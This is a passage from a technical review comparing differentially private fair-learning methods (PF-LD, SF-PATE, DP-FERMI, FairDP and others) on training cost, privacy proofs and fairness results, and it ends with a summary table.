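Nearly all of PF-LD's extra training time comes from privacy rather than fairness. Ordinary training computes one average gradient per batch, so larger batches make it faster, but private training has to compute and clip a separate gradient for each person. With batches of 256, PF-LD took about 50 times as long as the plain network, and with ten hidden layers about 70 times (11.8 seconds against 0.17). Private training also slowed down as batches grew, which clipping alone doesn't explain, because an epoch contains the same number of people whatever the batch size. Some of the extra time may come from how the authors wrote their code.

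On data of this size the delay is tolerable, because 100 epochs at 5.7 seconds each take under ten minutes. The authors hoped that newer software, which clips many gradients at once, would make private training up to ten times faster. Two years later, *SF-PATE* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reported that fairness constraints stop such software from working well. In that paper's tests, PF-LD took 116 seconds to train on Bank and 1,234 on Income, while the randomized-response method took 31 and 129. PF-LD did not finish one epoch in an hour on an image network with more than 23 million weights.

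## How the method compares with other private and fair methods

### Earlier methods

Before PF-LD, *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) proposed two methods for training fair models while protecting the sensitive attribute. Both were aimed mainly at equalized odds.

One of Jagielski and colleagues' methods adjusts a finished model by changing some of its decisions at random, at different rates for each group, until the groups' error rates roughly match. The data holder can work out those rates from a few counts, such as the number of repayers in group A whom the model approved, and needs to add noise only to those counts. But a lender using this method must know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, which PF-LD's setting rules out. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that this "isn't feasible (or legal) in certain applications".

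Their other method acts during training and is closer to PF-LD. It alternates between an "Auditor" step, which puts more weight on the fairness rules that the current classifier breaks, and a "Learner" step, which looks for a classifier with a low penalised error. The Auditor step uses noisy measurements. The Learner step uses the *exponential mechanism*, which picks a classifier at random and strongly favours those with low penalised error. Scoring every possible neural network this way is infeasible. Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, point out that the method's performance guarantees depend on this slow mechanism.

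Tran and colleagues left Jagielski's methods out of their tests because Mozannar's method had better error bounds and because Jagielski's methods had used large privacy budgets in earlier experiments. Lowy and colleagues put some of those budgets above ε = 100. Results at such large budgets don't show how the in-training method would have performed at ε = 1, so a direct test would still have been useful.

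Xu, Yuan and Wu (2019) made logistic regression private and fair with the *functional mechanism*, and Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the idea further in *Differentially Private and Fair Classification via Calibrated Functional Mechanism*. Both methods write the training objective, including a fairness penalty, as a polynomial in the model's weights and add noise to its coefficients. Training can then minimise the noisy polynomial for as many steps as necessary without further privacy loss, whereas every step of PF-LD adds to the privacy loss. The drawback is that a short polynomial can approximate the objective of logistic regression but not that of a deep network.

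### SF-PATE: noisy votes instead of noisy gradients

Fioretto's group returned to the problem in 2022 with SF-PATE. It splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on a small set of further records, and a final model, the student, learns from the noisy results. The method has two variants:

- **Fair student (SF_S-PATE).** The teachers predict each person's group from the features. The student trains on the true labels and the groups chosen by the vote, using an ordinary, non-private fair training method.
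- **Fair teachers (SF_T-PATE).** Each teacher trains under fairness constraints and predicts the label. The student learns to copy the winning labels and has no fairness constraint of its own.

The privacy argument is much simpler than PF-LD's. Each person's record goes to only one teacher, so changing that person's group can change at most one vote. When a vote changes, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the sensitivity is √2 regardless of group size or fairness definition. This avoids the problems with small groups and reversed gradients in PF-LD's proof.

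Every vote gives up some privacy, however, so the student can learn from only a few people. Tran and colleagues used 200 for the tabular datasets. With δ = 0.0001, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 88 votes on each count to reach ε = 1. When 300 teachers choose between two groups, the group with the most votes still wins after the noise is added about 99% of the time if they all agree, and about 79% of the time if they split 200 to 100. Randomized response at the same ε keeps a person's true group 73% of the time, so voting gives better group labels when the features predict the group well.

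A majority vote can be unfair even when every teacher is fair. Suppose every teacher approves 40% of each group. If the teachers all approve the same people in group A, the majority vote also approves 40% of that group. But if they approve different people in group B, so that each applicant is approved by only 40% of the teachers, the majority vote approves nobody in that group. The fairness theorem for this variant excludes such cases by assuming that the pattern of votes and true labels is similar in every group.

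Tran and colleagues compared both variants of SF-PATE with PF-LD and randomized response on four tabular datasets, repeating each experiment 100 times. The fair-teacher variant outperformed both other methods throughout, and the fair-student variant usually did. On average, SF-PATE's accuracy was within 2% of that of its non-private versions.

SF-PATE was also faster than PF-LD. On Income, training a model with ε = 1 took PF-LD 1,234 seconds and SF-PATE's fair-student variant 55. The times were 575 and 30 seconds on credit-card data, and 31 and 8 seconds on a smaller medical dataset. The largest of these speed-ups is about 22-fold, well short of the "two order of magnitude" speed-up claimed in the paper. The difference mattered most on face images with ResNet-50, a large network, where PF-LD could not complete an epoch in an hour and SF-PATE finished training in 28 minutes.

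PF-LD's developers ran this comparison, so they presumably knew how to use the method. They chose its clipping limits on a separate evaluation set but kept its noise settings fixed. They also used batches of 32 for every method, a size that suits PF-LD badly. In their version of Bank, the smaller group is people over 60, who make up at most about 8% of the data. At least a quarter of random batches would contain no more than one of them, and PF-LD's noise formula breaks down in such batches. Larger batches might have narrowed the gap in fairness.

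SF-PATE's main advantage over PF-LD in handling new fairness definitions is that nobody has to recalculate how much noise to add. The paper goes further and presents SF-PATE as able to handle definitions that PF-LD cannot. Its example requires the groups to match on both the average score and the average squared score, so that approval rates stay similar if the lender later moves its threshold. PF-LD could handle this definition too, since it can clip a squared score as easily as a score, but moving one person between groups would then affect four group averages instead of two, so it would need more noise.

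### DP-FERMI: a method with a convergence proof

Lowy and colleagues designed DP-FERMI to address PF-LD's lack of a proof that training converges to a good solution. DP-FERMI's proof holds for training with batches, provided the batches are large enough.

Its penalty measures how strongly predictions depend on group membership. For demographic parity, the measure is

Σ p(j, r)² / (p(j) · p(r)) − 1,

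where p(j, r) is the share of people who belong to group r and receive prediction j, and the sum covers every combination. It is zero exactly when predictions and groups are independent. In the lending example, where the lender approves 66 of 100 people in group A and 42 of 100 in group B, it comes to about 0.058. A version for equalized odds applies the same idea among people with the same true label.

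The advantage of this measure is that DP-FERMI can rewrite it as an average over individuals, using a small table of extra numbers, so a random batch gives the right gradient on average. Each batch then leads to two noisy updates. One changes the model's weights to lower the penalised loss, and the other changes the table to raise it.

PF-LD's penalty lacks this property because it uses absolute values. Suppose a lender approves exactly half of each group overall. In batches with ten people from each group, the approval rates will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance, and PF-LD would penalise that difference even though the overall rates are equal.

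The convergence proof shows only that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights barely affect the penalised loss. The model at that point need not be the best available, or a fair one. The bound also gets worse as the model grows. All else being equal, it is about 125 times larger for the 1.6-million-weight image network that Lowy and colleagues tested than for their logistic regression on census data.

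DP-FERMI's privacy proof also has a gap. The method scales each person's contribution by the exact size of their group, so moving one person to another group slightly changes the contributions of everyone else in both groups. The proof accounts only for the change in the moved person's contribution. With batches of 1,024 from about 36,000 people, the omitted change is typically about 1.4% of the sensitivity the proof allows for, but it occurs in every batch, including those that don't contain the moved person. Scaling by public estimates of the group sizes would remove this error.

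### How far DP-FERMI beat PF-LD

The main tests used logistic regression on four tabular datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. For demographic parity, Lowy and colleagues averaged results over 15 random seeds at ε = 0.5, 1, 3 and 9. DP-FERMI had the better tradeoff between fairness and accuracy in every setting. They report that, at equal accuracy, it improved on PF-LD's demographic parity violations by an average of 79.6% (median 65.9%) and on its equalized odds violations by an average of 96.7% (median 90.0%).

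These percentages probably state how much larger PF-LD's violations were than DP-FERMI's, not how much DP-FERMI reduced them. No reduction can exceed 100%, so if half the values were at or below 90.0%, the average reduction could be at most 95.0%, but the reported average is 96.7%. If so, PF-LD's demographic parity gaps were on average about 1.8 times as large as DP-FERMI's, which is still a clear win for DP-FERMI. If the 79.6% were a reduction, PF-LD's gaps would be about five times as large.

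PF-LD's settings are the main uncertainty. Lowy and colleagues say they carefully tuned all the rival methods, but their appendix lists the learning rates, clipping limits and penalty weights only for DP-FERMI. PF-LD's results depend heavily on its clipping limit, and Fioretto and his colleagues suspected that tuning would improve their scores. A badly chosen limit could account for part of the difference. The tests also used a much simpler model than the neural networks PF-LD was designed for.

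The PF-LD paper did not compare PF-LD with Jagielski's method, but the equalized-odds tests on census and credit-card data included both. DP-FERMI beat both older methods at every privacy level.

Lowy and colleagues tried to adapt PF-LD to predict nine age ranges from face images while treating five racial groups alike. Training was unstable and mostly produced models that gave every face the same prediction. DP-FERMI produced usable models, but with ε between 10 and 200, which is too high for the formal privacy guarantee to mean much.

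DP-FERMI and SF-PATE each beat PF-LD in tests run by their own developers, but those tests don't establish which of the two is better. DP-FERMI's developers could not compare it with SF-PATE because the SF-PATE code was not public and they failed to reproduce SF-PATE's results on face images.

### Whether privacy itself harms small groups

Much of the literature on privacy and fairness studies a different problem from the one Fioretto's method addresses. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Their private gender classifier was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than in the non-private model. They traced the effect to clipping and noise, which interfere more with learning from small or complex groups.

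*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes privacy's unequal effect on different groups' accuracy from fairness within a private model. A private model might satisfy demographic parity even though privacy reduced accuracy far more for one group than for another.

The DP-SGD finding doesn't apply directly to PF-LD, which leaves the ordinary loss unclipped and adds noise only for the fairness term. But that noise affects every weight in the network and could reduce accuracy more for a small group. Comparing each group's accuracy under F-LD and PF-LD would show whether it does, but Tran and colleagues report only overall accuracy and the largest gap between groups.

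Cummings, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved a stricter limit in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness*. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, no classifier can be differentially private with δ = 0, satisfy equal opportunity exactly and be more accurate than a constant prediction. Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that applies to people whose true label is positive, such as loan applicants who would repay.

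A version of the argument adapted to attribute-level privacy shows why privacy and exact fairness conflict. When δ is zero, any model that training could produce from one assignment of people to groups must also be possible under every other assignment. If training always gives an exactly fair model, that model must therefore be fair under every assignment. But a model that approves some repayers and refuses others is as unfair as possible under the assignment that puts all the approved repayers in group A and all the refused ones in group B. The model must therefore approve every repayer in the data or none.

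PF-LD's aim is compatible with this limit because the method allows a small δ and tries to shrink the gap without guaranteeing that it is exactly zero. For example, a model that usually leaves a gap of 2 points doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Recent work

*FairDP* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the SaTML conference in 2025, addresses the lack of fairness guarantees. Its first author is Khang Tran, not Cuong Tran, who led the work on PF-LD. FairDP protects a person's whole record, including whether it is in the data, but still requires trusting a central server with everyone's group. At each step it trains a separate copy of the model on each group, adds noise to each copy's gradient and averages the copies with equal weight, so that a large group cannot dominate.

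It then calculates an upper limit on the fairness violation. The reasoning is that noise in the final layer makes decisions partly random, and random decisions cannot favour a group. The general formula gives a very weak limit in practice. For example, it allows a gap of 100 points between two groups when the learning rate is 0.005 and the final layer's weights have the tightest limit that Khang Tran and colleagues used. This example also uses illustrative values of 1 for the clipping limit, 1 for the noise scale and 100 people per group in each batch. Tran and colleagues therefore also offer a tighter limit, which they estimate from the training data with 95% confidence. This limit assumes that future applicants will resemble the people in that data.

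On census income data at ε = 0.5, FairDP cut the demographic parity gap from 0.079 to 0.014, and accuracy fell by about 4%. Its fairness improved as privacy got stronger, while PF-LD's worsened. Some of FairDP's fairness may come from a model that rarely predicts "yes". Tightening the limit on the final layer's weights from 1.0 to 0.25 reduced the gap to zero, but it also lowered accuracy to 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 that predicting "no" for everyone in that dataset would achieve.

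FairDP's developers didn't test it against PF-LD, and they left out DP-FERMI because its code was unfinished. Their scores also can't be compared with those in the PF-LD paper, because the plain model's gap on census data was 0.079 in their tests and 0.181 in that paper.

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) extends guarantees for demographic parity to predictions with more than two classes. Its method, DP2DP, first estimates the probability of each class, then uses DP-SGD to learn corrections that bring the groups' prediction rates together. The expected violation is at most a chosen tolerance plus error terms that depend on the amount of data, the noise and the number of training steps. With K classes, the correction stage learns only 2K weights, so it adds noise to far fewer numbers than PF-LD, which perturbs every weight in the network.

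In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming and Sanyal (2026) instead try to maximize accuracy for the group that the model serves worst. Their method adjusts how often training samples each group and how tightly it clips that group's gradients, so that harder-to-learn groups count for more without a large increase in noise. It achieved substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods without lowering the overall average. Accuracy parity, one of PF-LD's targets, doesn't require the worst-served group's accuracy to improve, because a network can also close the gap by making more mistakes on the group it served better.

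The table compares PF-LD with the methods closest to it.

| Method | What it protects | Who must be trusted | Fairness definitions | What its authors prove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PF-LD | Group | Data holder | Demographic parity, equalized odds, accuracy parity | Privacy, but the proof has gaps | Slow training; noisy with small groups |
| Learner–Auditor training (2018) | Group | Data holder | Mainly equalized odds | Privacy and limits on error | Impractical for large models |
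| Randomized response | Group | Nobody, if people scramble their own data | Mainly equalized odds | Privacy with δ = 0 and limits on error | Heavy noise, especially with many groups |
| SF-PATE | Group; also labels in one form of the fair-teacher variant | Data holder | Any with a non-private training method | Privacy; fairness under strong assumptions | Hundreds of teachers to train and store |
| DP-FERMI | Group, or all data with more noise | Data holder | Demographic parity, equalized odds and similar | Privacy, with a small gap; convergence | Noise does more damage in large models |
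| FairDP | Whole record | Central server | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Privacy and a limit on unfairness | Needs enough data from every group |
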